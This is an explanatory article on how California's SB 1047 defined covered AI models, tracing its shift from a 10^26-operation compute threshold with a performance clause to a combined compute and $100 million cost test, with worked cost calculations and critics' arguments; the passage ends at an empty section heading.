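# How California's SB 1047 paired a 10^26 compute threshold with a $100 million cost floor

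## The bill and its first definition of a covered model, February to May 2024

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) would have put safety duties on companies that train the largest AI models. Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill and introduced it on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups backed it from outside the legislature as co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The duties applied to the developer of a "covered model", an AI model large enough to meet the bill's definition. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, the developer would have had to guard the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down completely, and follow a written safety protocol with specified tests. It could not have trained or released the model while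 an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm remained. It would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, unless an exemption applied, certify its compliance every year. The state's Attorney General could have sued over violations. Both houses passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

The bill's definition of a covered model determined who owed these duties. The version that reached the governor required both more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training and a cost of more than $100 million. Until June 2024, the bill had no cost test and defined covered models by training operations and model performance.

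### Counting the arithmetic in a training run

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts its data well. This takes arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, and training compute is the total number of those operations over the whole run. It is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one calculation on numbers that can have a fractional part. SB 1047 also counted arithmetic on whole numbers, so its threshold was 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or a one followed by 26 zeros.

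As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, which mattered because SB 1047's duties began before then.

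The February draft of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), used a total of 10^26 operations (FLOP) as its threshold for models. For computing clusters, it used a speed of 10^20 operations per second (FLOP per second). The two units are easy to mix up because people write both as "FLOPS". A cluster's operator had to check on customers renting enough power to train a covered model. A cluster running at the threshold speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

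No cluster runs at peak speed, though, because chips have to wait for data and for each other. The share of peak speed that a training run achieves is its utilisation. At 40 percent utilisation, which is plausible for a large run, the eleven and a half days become 29.

Developers who rent their chips pay by the GPU-hour, meaning one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) for one hour. Operations and GPU-hours convert into each other like this:

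operations = GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

A chip in roughly the class of Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip in 2024, has a peak of 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, it performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations per hour, so a run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million GPU-hours, or close to four months on 25,000 chips. At 30 percent utilisation, the same run needs about 93 million GPU-hours and costs a third more in chip rental. That extra cost had no legal effect under the February definition, because the number of operations was unchanged.

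### Where the figure of 10^26 came from

Wiener took the 10^26 figure from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report to the federal government above that number of operations. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that SB 1047's threshold mirrored the order's. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the federal reports would cover the training itself, the cybersecurity around it, who owned and held the weights, and the results of performance tests. SB 1047 used the same threshold to impose obligations much heavier than reporting, backed by civil penalties.

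In early 2024, no model was known to have used 10^26 FLOP in training. In a statement that the committee quoted, Wiener estimated that the largest models so far had used "only about 10^25 FLOP", a tenth of the threshold and also the figure in the European Union's AI Act. He had to estimate because the leading companies did not publish their totals. The committee named GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as the frontier models of the day and thought only a handful of organisations could reach 10^26. Another law firm, Benesch, told its clients that the bill focused on models representing the current state of the art. By Wiener's estimate, that description was a generation too early, because the models then on sale were well below the compute threshold.

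Wiener defended the 10^26 figure by arguing that a model's average performance rises predictably with training compute, while its performance on any single task rises less predictably. Safety testers had found warning signs in existing models but no hazardous capabilities. The next generation would be substantially larger, and nobody could rule out such capabilities without testing. This argument supports 10^26 as the point where testing becomes prudent, without implying that danger starts there.

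A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the compute threshold on two grounds. It predicted that any such threshold would be obsolete within a year, a problem Wiener had tried to address by including a clause about performance in the definition. It also objected to equating size with risk, arguing that a small model can be more dangerous than a large one and that the definition would therefore be both too broad and too narrow. This second objection applies to every compute threshold and is hard to answer in full, but a developer knows in advance how much compute a model will use, whereas nobody knows what the model can do until it exists.

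### The wording, version by version

The bill went through six versions before the Senate voted on it in May. *Bill Texts* (2024), from the legislation tracker LegiScan, lists the version introduced on 7 February and amended versions dated 20 March, 8 April, 16 April, 30 April and 16 May.

The February text covered a model that met either of two criteria. Under the first, a model qualified if its training had used more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or if it could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on the benchmarks (standard tests) commonly used for state-of-the-art models. Similarity was to be determined by industry best practices and "relevant standard setting organizations". The second criterion covered a model that fell below "the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but was "of otherwise similar general capability".

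The definition was roughly drafted. It set no threshold on any benchmark, so it is unclear what a model was supposed to fall below. The second criterion did not mention compute. The phrase "in 2024" could be read two ways. If it limited the date of training, a run of 10^27 operations in 2025 would not have met the plain compute test and could have been covered only through the comparison of performance. If it set a standard for comparison, it referred to the level of performance that 10^26 operations achieved with the methods of 2024.

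The 20 March amendments reduced the first criterion to the compute threshold alone. The second became a performance clause, which covered a model whose computing power was "sufficiently large that it could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The amendments also removed the language about general capability and the mention of standard-setting organisations from the definition.

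The first criterion still contained the words "in 2024". The Judiciary Committee explained in a footnote that earlier amendments had left them in by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to remove them. The committee approved the bill by 9 votes to 0 on 2 April, on condition that it be amended, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). The California Legislature's text of 8 April removed the words from the first criterion but kept them in the second.

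The next version of the bill, dated 16 April, kept the definition but revised the exemption from the duties. By then one word of the title had changed, and the bill was called the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024).

| Text | Compute criterion | Performance criterion | Name of the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024" | Similar performance on common benchmarks, or similar general capability | Positive safety determination |
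| 20 March | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024" | Enough compute to expect performance similar to or greater than that of a model trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024 | Positive safety determination |
| 8 April | More than 10^26 operations | As in March | Positive safety determination |
| 16 April | More than 10^26 operations | As in March | Limited duty exemption |

The performance clause evidently remained in the bill after the final two rounds of Senate amendments, on 30 April and 16 May. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* presents Wiener's later cost test as his response to several complaints, including those about that clause.

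In its analysis of the tidier March version, the Judiciary Committee still found "a lack of clarity" in the definition and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. The February draft had partly answered that question by referring to standard-setting organisations, but the amendments had deleted the reference. Wiener promised to keep working on the issue.

A more awkward problem, which the committee did not raise, was that the definition compared models with one trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and by Wiener's own estimate no such model existed when the committee met. A developer would have had to guess the scores of both that hypothetical model and its own untrained model, then compare them.

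### Why the scope would have grown

The compute threshold would have covered more models as companies spent more on training, and MultiState reports that critics expected many models to exceed it in the near future. The performance clause would also have widened the bill's scope, even if training runs had not grown.

Researchers keep finding better training methods, model designs and ways of choosing data, so the compute needed for a given level of performance falls over time. Suppose it falls by a factor *g* each year. Then the number of operations needed in year *t* to match a 2024 model trained on 10^26 is

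10^26 / *g*^(*t* − 2024)

With *g* set at 3, purely for illustration, the figure is about 3.3 × 10^25 operations in 2025 and 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026, roughly the size of the largest runs of early 2024, all of which had been exempt. By 2028 it is 1.2 × 10^24, about one-eightieth of the compute threshold. Slower progress would delay this, but at any rate above zero the clause covers smaller and smaller runs without a vote of the legislature or a decision by a regulator.

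The April amendments removed "in 2024" from the compute criterion, which made the threshold permanent instead of letting it expire. They kept the phrase in the performance criterion, where it tied the comparison to models trained with 2024 methods. If they had removed it there too, a developer in 2028 would have had to compare its model with one trained on 10^26 operations using 2028 methods. Matching that model would take about 10^26 operations, which the compute criterion already covered, so the performance criterion would have added almost nothing.

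The committee said the clause was meant to keep the bill covering models powerful enough to cause critical harm, even as the measures used to identify them changed. That purpose makes sense, because if a model trained on 10^26 operations in 2024 deserves testing for what it might be able to do, so does a model with the same abilities trained on less compute. With a compute threshold alone, increasingly capable models would fall below the threshold as algorithms improved.

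MultiState describes a worry that the rules would eventually cover smaller models of similar general ability. Some years on, a start-up or a university laboratory would be able to reach a level of performance that only the richest companies could reach in 2024, and the clause would have imposed on it all the duties designed for those companies. By then people would also know much more about whether models at that level were dangerous, but only the exemption, not the definition, could take that knowledge into account.

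### The exemption for harmless models

The February draft called the exemption a "positive safety determination". A developer could make one if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for changes others might make to the model after training.

The bill's list of hazardous capabilities included helping to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties, and causing at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included a model acting on its own to cause $500 million of damage through conduct that would be criminal in a human, and threats of comparable severity. In each case, the harm had to be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. A capability counted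 even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data) to bring the capability out.

A developer could claim the exemption before or after training. Before training, it could rely on a comparison with another model. Under the 8 April text, its model had to be expected to score lower on every relevant benchmark, and be no more capable in general, than either a non-covered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or a model that already had a positive safety determination. After training, the developer could rely on tests of the finished model. Either way, it had to send a certification to the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator that the bill would have created inside the state's Department of Technology. A certification made before training was under penalty of perjury.

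The comparison with a non-covered model would have helped a developer that used more than 10^26 operations to train a mediocre model. It would have done very little to offset the widening scope, because a model covered for its performance would normally outscore any model outside the definition. The comparison with an already exempt model could have offset more. Once one company had certified a strong model as harmless, every developer with a weaker model could have claimed the exemption too, so the number of exempt models could have grown along with the number of covered ones.

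That depended on another developer certifying a model first. The companies with the strongest models would have had the most difficulty ruling out hazardous capabilities, and their lawyers would have been reluctant to let them swear that they had. If those companies held back, a small developer in 2028 would have had no stronger certified model to compare with its own and would have had to run the whole testing programme itself. It would also have had to do so if its model beat the certified one on a single benchmark.

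The industry coalition argued that the exemption could not work at all, because a developer needs a trained model in order to test it and the bill forbade training until the developer had ruled the hazards out. The coalition called this a "perpetual catch-22". The committee replied that the coalition had misread the bill. Before training, a developer had only to determine *whether* it could make a positive safety determination. If it could not, it could train the model with the safeguards in place, test it afterwards and try again, although a separate provision barred training where an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The committee's reading of the text seems the stronger one. But the committee made a large concession in saying that it expected most developers to be unable to make the determination before training. The exemption could relieve those developers only after they had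 met all the pre-training duties.

Amendments softened the scheme slightly. A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith would count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. The 16 April text then renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall" to "may", so a developer no longer had to determine whether it qualified. This resolved most of the catch-22 complaint, since a developer could now skip the question and accept the duties. The standard of proof did not change. The text that the California Legislature sent to the governor in September has no equivalent exemption.

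### The Senate vote

In the spring versions of the bill, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Supporters also used a dollar figure to explain whom the bill was aimed at. Their explainer *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, which describes the bill with its performance clause, predicted that models above 10^26 operations would cost over $100 million to train. But the definition set no minimum cost, so a model that met the 2024 performance standard for $5 million would still have been covered.

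The bill reached the Senate floor with no cost test in its definition of a covered model. The Senate passed it on 21 May 2024 and sent it to the Assembly, as the law firm Orrick (2024) reported. An Assembly committee analysis from the following month gives the vote as 32 to 1.

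## June 2024: the $100 million cost test is added

On 20 May 2024, the day before the Senate vote, Wiener (2024) wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that he was considering amendments to the definition of a covered model and would hold a town hall. He said some critics had raised good-faith concerns that the bill's wording could burden small developers and academic researchers. He also described the models the bill covered as "today costing over $100 million", although the definition did not yet contain a dollar figure.

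One complaint was about the performance clause. In a letter of 8 May, the Software and Information Industry Association and nine other business groups told the Senate Appropriations Committee that there was "little to no certainty" about what it meant in practice (SIIA, 2024).

After the Senate vote, startups and open-source developers became more vocal critics of the bill. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024), the critics included partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, said that he and others had talked to Wiener's office early on and went public because they felt it had not taken their concerns seriously enough. Open-source developers, whose models anyone can download and modify, feared liability for what others built with them. The AI Alliance, whose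 members include Meta and IBM, had objected in May that the bill would burden open-source work and limit startups' access to advanced models. Governor Newsom, whose signature the bill needed, had recently warned against over-regulating AI.

Wiener announced the cost test at the town hall on 30 May 2024. Transformer's *Wiener* describes the event, and Bloomberg Law gives its date. Wiener said a covered model would soon have to cost at least $100 million to train as well as exceed the compute threshold. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said. Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the bill's sponsors, said the definition was aimed at "a very narrow group of developers", meaning the few companies that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

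The announcement could reassure startups that trained their own models, but it did less for those that built on Meta's. Meta could afford to train models above both thresholds, and these startups worried that it would stop publishing them. Wiener promised separate amendments on open source.

### The old and new definitions

The California Legislature's amended text appeared on 5 June, six days after the town hall. It deleted the performance clause and added a cost test, joined to the compute threshold by "and", so a model had to meet both to be covered.

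| | Before 5 June | From 5 June |
|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Performance test | Enough compute to expect performance similar to or greater than that of a model trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024 | None |
| Cost test | None | That computing power would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices |
| What a covered model had to meet | Either test | Both tests |

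The $100 million cost floor would have risen with inflation from 2026. The developer was to reasonably assess the price as of the time of training.

Deleting the performance clause removed the comparison with a hypothetical model and stopped the definition from covering ever smaller training runs. The cost floor excluded runs that passed 10^26 operations for less than $100 million. Wiener could have deleted the clause without adding the cost floor, which would have left a compute threshold that any developer could check with one calculation.

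### Four training runs

Whether a run passes one line says little about whether it passes the other, because the price of an operation depends on the chips, the rental market and the utilisation. Here are four hypothetical runs:

| Run | Operations | Cost at average cloud prices | Before 5 June | From 5 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10^26 | $250 million | Covered | Covered |
| B | 1.2 × 10^26 | $85 million | Covered | Not covered |
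| C | 7 × 10^25 | $130 million | Covered only if it met the performance test | Not covered |
| D | 10^25 | $10 million | Covered only if it met the performance test | Not covered |

Run A produces the kind of model Wiener and Kagan had in mind. Run B uses newer chips efficiently, so it exceeds the compute threshold for less than $100 million, and the cost floor exempts it. Run C costs more than run B but does fewer operations, perhaps because its developer rents older chips and doesn't supply them with data fast enough. The cost floor doesn't affect run C, which was already below 10^26 operations.

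The deleted performance clause could have covered runs C and D. With training methods about 43 percent more efficient than those of 2024, run C would match a 2024 model trained on 10^26 operations, so the clause would cover it. The clause would cover run D only after a tenfold improvement in efficiency.

Adding a condition with "and" can only shrink the set of covered models or leave it as it was, because every model that meets both conditions already met the original one. Let *O* be the set of models above 10^26 operations, *P* the set that meets the performance test and *M* the set above $100 million. The old definition covered *O* ∪ *P*, meaning every model in at least one of the two sets. The new one covered *O* ∩ *M*, the models in both. Therefore

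*O* ∩ *M* ⊆ *O* ⊆ *O* ∪ *P*

Deleting the performance clause is the step from right to middle, and adding the cost floor is the step from middle to left. Neither change can add a model that the old definition excluded. Joining the tests with "or" would have given *O* ∪ *M*, which includes run C and any other run that cost more than $100 million, even if it used fewer than 10^26 operations.

The change probably exempted no existing model in June 2024, since none was known to have used 10^26 operations, but it mattered for models that companies would train later.

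### Wiener's letter of 1 July

Opposition continued after the amendment. Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains startups, led an open letter against the bill. More than 140 startups signed it, according to From the New World, a newsletter that also opposed the bill. On 1 July Wiener replied to Y Combinator and a16z together.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, gave a separate reason for each test. The compute threshold excluded models that, on the evidence then available, could not cause critical harm. That evidence came from testers who had looked for highly hazardous capabilities in the models already on the market, all of which were below 10^26 operations. The cost floor kept the bill focused on "only the largest and most powerful models". He wrote that his commitment to avoid "unintentionally sweeping in startups" had led to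 several amendments, including the cost floor.

Y Combinator had warned that courts might apply the bill to ordinary software such as Google's search algorithm. Wiener answered, correctly, that the two thresholds made such a reading implausible. To be covered, a search algorithm would have had to count as an AI model and be trained with more than 10^26 operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million.

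His summary of the bill was looser than its text, which defined the models it covered without mentioning the age, size or revenue of the company behind them. He wrote several times that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups" or something close to that, and Fortune (2024) similarly simplified it to a rule for companies whose spending and computing power were both above set levels. Under the bill's definition, a two-year-old company would have owed all the duties if it had carried out run A, while Google would have owed none of them for that model if it had carried out run B.

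### Would the dollar test replace the compute test?

In *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed most of the June changes but thought the earlier test was better, objecting that a model now had to meet both the compute threshold and the cost floor. He wrote, "Effectively, the 10^26 requirement is dead," because he expected the price of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million before the end of 2024. After that, any run that passed the cost floor would also have passed the compute threshold, so only the cost floor would matter.

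His figures came from a March calculation, *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour and 40 percent utilisation. He also assumed training with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but double the chip's speed to about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. On those assumptions, 10^26 operations take 34.7 million GPU-hours and cost $69 million. Clark then added 50 percent for bugs and failed attempts, for a total of $104 million. For the older A100 chip, at 80 cents an hour and 60 percent utilisation, he got $119 million before any allowance for failures.

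By Clark's estimates, 10^26 operations in early 2024 could cost more or less than $100 million, depending on the chip, the number format and whether failed attempts counted. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same H100 run would have cost about $139 million. This is why Wiener could describe the bill in May as covering models that cost over $100 million, and why the amendment, which wrote the approximate 2024 price into the definition, looked at first like a clarification.

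Mowshowitz's point was that the fact would not last. The joined tests produce one effective threshold, which is the number of operations above which a run meets both of them:

effective threshold = the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million ÷ price per operation)

At Clark's A100 price, $100 million buys only 8.4 × 10^25 operations, so any model above the compute threshold also exceeds the cost floor. At his lowest H100 price, $100 million buys 1.44 × 10^26 operations, which becomes the effective threshold. If 10^26 operations cost $50 million, the effective threshold is 2 × 10^26, and at $25 million it is 4 × 10^26.

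Better training methods add to the effect because each operation then yields more capability. Suppose, for illustration, that 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024, that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, and that methods become three times as efficient each year. By 2026 a developer could spend $100 million on 1.96 × 10^26 operations, each as effective as nine in 2024. The model would match one trained on about 1.8 × 10^27 operations in 2024, yet it would still be exempt. The old performance clause would have covered it easily. Mowshowitz was therefore right that a bill that had "strengthened over time" would now weaken.

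How much this mattered is less clear. Mowshowitz expected the biggest models to soon use far more compute than $100 million could buy, so anyone training a $100 million model in 2026 would be following a developer who had already trained a larger one. The smaller model's developer could then have claimed the limited duty exemption anyway, so leaving the model out of the definition saved little more than paperwork. Mowshowitz also thought the new wording made it absurd to claim that the bill threatened academics or small businesses.

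The June text made it easier to claim the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities. It asked developers for "reasonable assurance" that a model lacked such capabilities, whereas earlier drafts had asked them to exclude the possibility. Two weeks later, the California Assembly's privacy committee proposed removing the exemption. Without it, the cost floor determined whether a developer had to write a safety protocol, assess its model's risks and, from 2028, pay for outside audits.

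Readers debated the critique in the comments on a copy of *SB 1047 Is Weakened* on the forum LessWrong. Akash thought "mildly weakened" was more accurate, because dangerous capabilities would probably appear first in the most expensive models and the bill would still cover the leading companies. Akash accepted that this argument would fail in the long run, once a model costing less than $100 million could be dangerous. Another reader, who had earlier proposed a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, argued that the world might already have changed radically by then and that governments would have had time to respond. This reader worried most about a hazardous model arriving very soon or a sudden jump in capability from better algorithms.

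These replies are good if the bill was meant to catch the first dangerous model, which was close to how Wiener described his aim. They are weaker if it was also meant to make later developers take care with the same capabilities. They also depend on the leading companies continuing to spend well over $100 million on a single model, which was a reasonable forecast in 2024 but not something the bill could ensure. The Assembly committee acknowledged that the legislature might have to change the cost floor if runs of 10^26 operations became cheap and also proved dangerous.

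### The rival who trains six months later

Falling prices also led to a complaint about fairness. On 14 June, according to ALEC Action (2024), a group of mostly free-market organisations, including the International Center for Law & Economics, sent the legislature a joint letter. They argued that it was nonsensical for a company that trained a model above the threshold to face regulation "in perpetuity" when a competitor could train a model six months later, at lower prices, and face none.

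A cost floor priced at the time of training can cover one developer's run but not a rival's identical run six months later, whereas a flat compute threshold treats both alike. This difference affects only runs near the floor. If prices fall by 30 percent a year, or about 16 percent in six months, a run that cost $115 million in January would cost about $96 million in July, and a rival who trained then would not be covered. A run that cost $250 million in January would still cost about $209 million in July, and the rival would have to wait about two and a half years for the cost to fall below $100 million. At that rate of decline, a rival training six months later would still be covered if the first run cost more than about $120 million.

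"In perpetuity" was an exaggeration, because under the version the Assembly committee considered on 18 June, a developer had to certify compliance each year only while people were using the model commercially or publicly, or could still obtain it for such use. The duties also applied to each model separately, so the first company's next model would be exempt if it cost less than $100 million, just as the rival's would.

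The safety problem behind the fairness complaint is harder to dismiss. If the first company's tests had shown that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, the rival's identical model would have been just as dangerous, but SB 1047 would not have required the rival to test or restrict it. Wiener pointed out in his July letter that people harmed by any model, large or small, could already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law. This is only a partial answer, because lawsuits would compensate some victims afterwards and the bill was supposed to make developers act before anyone was harmed.

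The signatories also warned that a training run's cost is not always easy to state, and that the Frontier Model Division, the proposed regulator, would have a reason to examine companies' finances to check that they were not training covered models. The bill reduced this problem by pricing compute at market rates, so the developer's own accounts did not determine the cost. A regulator would still have needed records of the chips and hours used. Mowshowitz had little sympathy for developers unsure whether their models cost $100 million, since they could simply comply.

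### Money raised and money spent on one model

On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered Wiener's letter, calling the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" and saying that even early-stage AI startups "routinely" had training costs above it. As evidence, the firm wrote that many AI startups, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million to train their models.

That evidence is about company funding, but the bill counted only the cost of the computing power used to train a single model. Funding also pays for salaries, data, offices, experiments, the computing that serves customers, and usually several models over several years. Suppose a startup raises $300 million and spends $180 million of it on compute. If $60 million of that goes to experiments and serving customers, and the rest trains three separate models at $40 million each, every model is well below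 the $100 million floor. To be covered, a model would also have to pass 10^26 operations.

Other evidence suggests that such runs were rare. Clark had written in March that very few American companies were likely to have spent $100 million on a single big training run. In its letter, a16z identified at least three models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. Google and Meta were among the largest companies in the world, and OpenAI had billions of dollars from Microsoft. The 3 × 10^25 threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, which a16z treated as a separate way for startups to fall under the bill.

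The firm also predicted that technical progress would soon bring many startups over the thresholds. It cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost, and compared the bill to 1990s export controls, whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone. Four days later, Engine (2024), a startup advocacy group, called the amended thresholds an improvement but still arbitrary, because compute would get cheaper and startups might soon train such models.

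This criticism is fair for a compute threshold used alone, and it was the problem with the export controls, which counted operations per second and ignored price. Adding a cost floor reverses the effect of cheaper chips. A startup that could buy 10^26 operations for $30 million in some later year would exceed the compute threshold but stay outside the bill. Mowshowitz started from the same fall in prices and concluded that the bill would cover too little, and he was right about the direction of the effect.

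The number of covered models could still have grown, because companies were spending more. The a16z letter quoted an estimate that the compute used to train AI models was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. If the price per operation fell by 30 percent in that year, the cost of a typical training run would still nearly triple. Some startups might then have followed the large companies in spending more than $100 million on computing power for a single model, and Wiener's amendment would not have exempted them.

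## Pricing a training run at average cloud market rates

To apply the $100 million test, a developer would have estimated the cost of renting the computing power for one training run from cloud providers, regardless of what it actually spent. The enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required the developer to make a reasonable assessment using "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training".

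### The wording of the clause

The clause priced the "quantity of computing power" used to train the model, the same quantity that had to exceed 10^26 operations, so no other expense counted towards the $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, described the affected models as those that "cost over $100 million in computing power to train".

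In June 2024, an amendment tied the prices to the start of training. The 5 June text of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) had "at the time of training" at the end of the clause, after "assessed by the developer". The phrase could have applied to the assessment, the prices or both, and it didn't specify a single date, since a large training run lasts for months. The committee proposed changing it to "at the start of training" and moving it next to the prices. The amended text of 20 June adopted the change, and Orrick quoted the new wording to its clients in July.

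Developers needed to know whether the bill covered a model before they trained it, because many of their duties, including the written safety protocol, began before training. If the price could change during the run, a developer might have learned that it had these duties only after it was too late to meet them.

GPU rental prices can change enough during a training run to move its cost across the $100 million line. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Suppose SB 1047 had been in force, and a developer had used about 14,000 H100s over those five months to perform 1.4 × 10^26 operations. That is about 50 million GPU-hours, which would cost $85 million at the October price and $118 million at the March price. The wording "at the start of training" would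 exempt the model, because it sets the cost at the October price. Under the 5 June wording, the developer could have argued that the model was exempt, and the state that it was covered.

The bill fixed the date for pricing the computing, but the amount a run would use remained uncertain. A developer might extend a run that was going well, and the enrolled bill had no rule for a run that started below the thresholds and finished above them. A cautious developer planning a run near either threshold would have complied from the start or capped the run in advance.

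The bill let the developer make the assessment itself, without anyone's approval. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech noted that the bill required only that the developer "reasonably" assess the value. If the Attorney General had sued a developer that claimed to be exempt, a court would have had to decide whether the assessment was reasonable.

Two provisions in the 5 June version of the bill might have made the assessment easier. The first required the Frontier Model Division to issue guidance by July 2026 on how to determine whether a model was covered, which could have included a pricing method. The committee's amendments replaced that guidance with a power to update the compute threshold. The second required operators of computing clusters to publish uniform price schedules, but it was removed before the bill reached the governor. The enrolled bill did not require the state to publish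 an average price.

### The cost of 10^26 operations

The cost of a run depends on the number of operations, the hourly rent of a chip and the number of operations that the chip performs in an hour:

cost = operations × price per GPU-hour ÷ operations per GPU-hour

An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilisation, it performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million GPU-hours.

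At $2 an hour, those GPU-hours cost about $140 million. At about $1.42 an hour, they cost $100 million, so a run reaches the compute threshold and the cost floor at the same time.

The 1.42 appears twice because $100 million for 10^26 operations is exactly one dollar per 10^18 operations. A run of 10^26 operations therefore costs exactly $100 million when a chip's hourly rent in dollars equals the number of operations it performs per hour, in units of 10^18. If the rent is higher, any run above the compute threshold also exceeds the cost floor, but if it is lower, some runs above the threshold are exempt.

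The bill counted an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so at equal utilisation a developer would have halved the cost of a run by switching to the faster 8-bit format, without changing the number of operations. In practice, utilisation tends to be lower in 8-bit arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) reports that, for a model the size of GPT-3 trained on H100s, better software raised utilisation during 2024 from 34 to 54 percent in 16-bit arithmetic and from 29.5 to 39.5 percent in 8-bit.

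SemiAnalysis puts the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental contract at $2.20 to $2.50 in the second quarter of 2024 and $2.00 to $2.70 in March 2026. Both ranges have a midpoint of $2.35. Customers who rented on demand, without a long commitment, paid about $3.90 in the second quarter of 2024. The table gives the cost of 10^26 operations at these prices and at the October 2025 low.

| Arithmetic and utilisation | GPU-hours | Cost at $1.70 (one-year, October 2025) | Cost at $2.35 (one-year, mid-2024 and March 2026) | Cost at $3.90 (on demand, mid-2024) | Hourly price at which the tests meet |
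|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 34% | 83 million | $140 million | $194 million | $322 million | $1.21 |
| 16-bit, 40% | 70 million | $119 million | $165 million | $274 million | $1.42 |
| 16-bit, 54% | 52 million | $88 million | $122 million | $203 million | $1.92 |
| 8-bit, 29.5% | 48 million | $81 million | $112 million | $186 million | $2.10 |
| 8-bit, 39.5% | 36 million | $60 million | $84 million | $139 million | $2.81 |

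At these prices, the cost floor would rarely have mattered for a developer that trained in 16-bit arithmetic, but it could easily have exempted an 8-bit run just above 10^26 operations.

Clark's estimates from March 2024 fit the same pattern. Mowshowitz quoted them as $70 million on H100s and $110 million on A100s, although Clark's own working gives $119 million for the second. On Clark's assumptions, a 10^26 run would cost $100 million if H100s rented for about $2.88 an hour or A100s for 67 cents. He assumed $2 for H100s, which puts that estimate below the floor, and 80 cents for A100s, which puts that one above it.

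Clark's $2 an hour was a guess at the discount a very large customer could get. SemiAnalysis reports rates of $2.50 to $3.10 for one-year H100 contracts in the first quarter of 2024. At those rates, his H100 estimate rises to between $87 million and $108 million, a range that includes the $100 million floor.

### The effective threshold

The effective threshold, the larger of 10^26 and the number of operations that $100 million buys, follows from the rental price and the chip's speed. Let *p* be the price of a GPU-hour in dollars and *q* the operations per GPU-hour in units of 10^18. Then $100 million buys 10^26 × *q* ÷ *p* operations, so

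effective threshold = 10^26 × the larger of 1 and *q* ÷ *p*

At a rent of $2.35 an hour, 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation gives a *q* ÷ *p* of about 0.6. This is below 1, so the effective threshold is the compute threshold, 10^26. 8-bit arithmetic at 39.5 percent utilisation gives 1.2, which raises the effective threshold to 1.2 × 10^26. At $1.70 an hour, the 8-bit threshold is about 1.7 × 10^26.

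Two developers could therefore have faced different effective thresholds on the same day. If each performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations at a rent of $2.35, the bill would have covered the one using 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation and exempted the one using 8-bit at 39.5 percent, even if their models were equally capable. This difference is hard to justify on safety grounds, though it follows from the aim of keeping cheaper runs out of the bill. Foley & Lardner expected $100 million to buy more computing power over time, which corresponds to a rising *q* ÷ *p*.

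### Which average price

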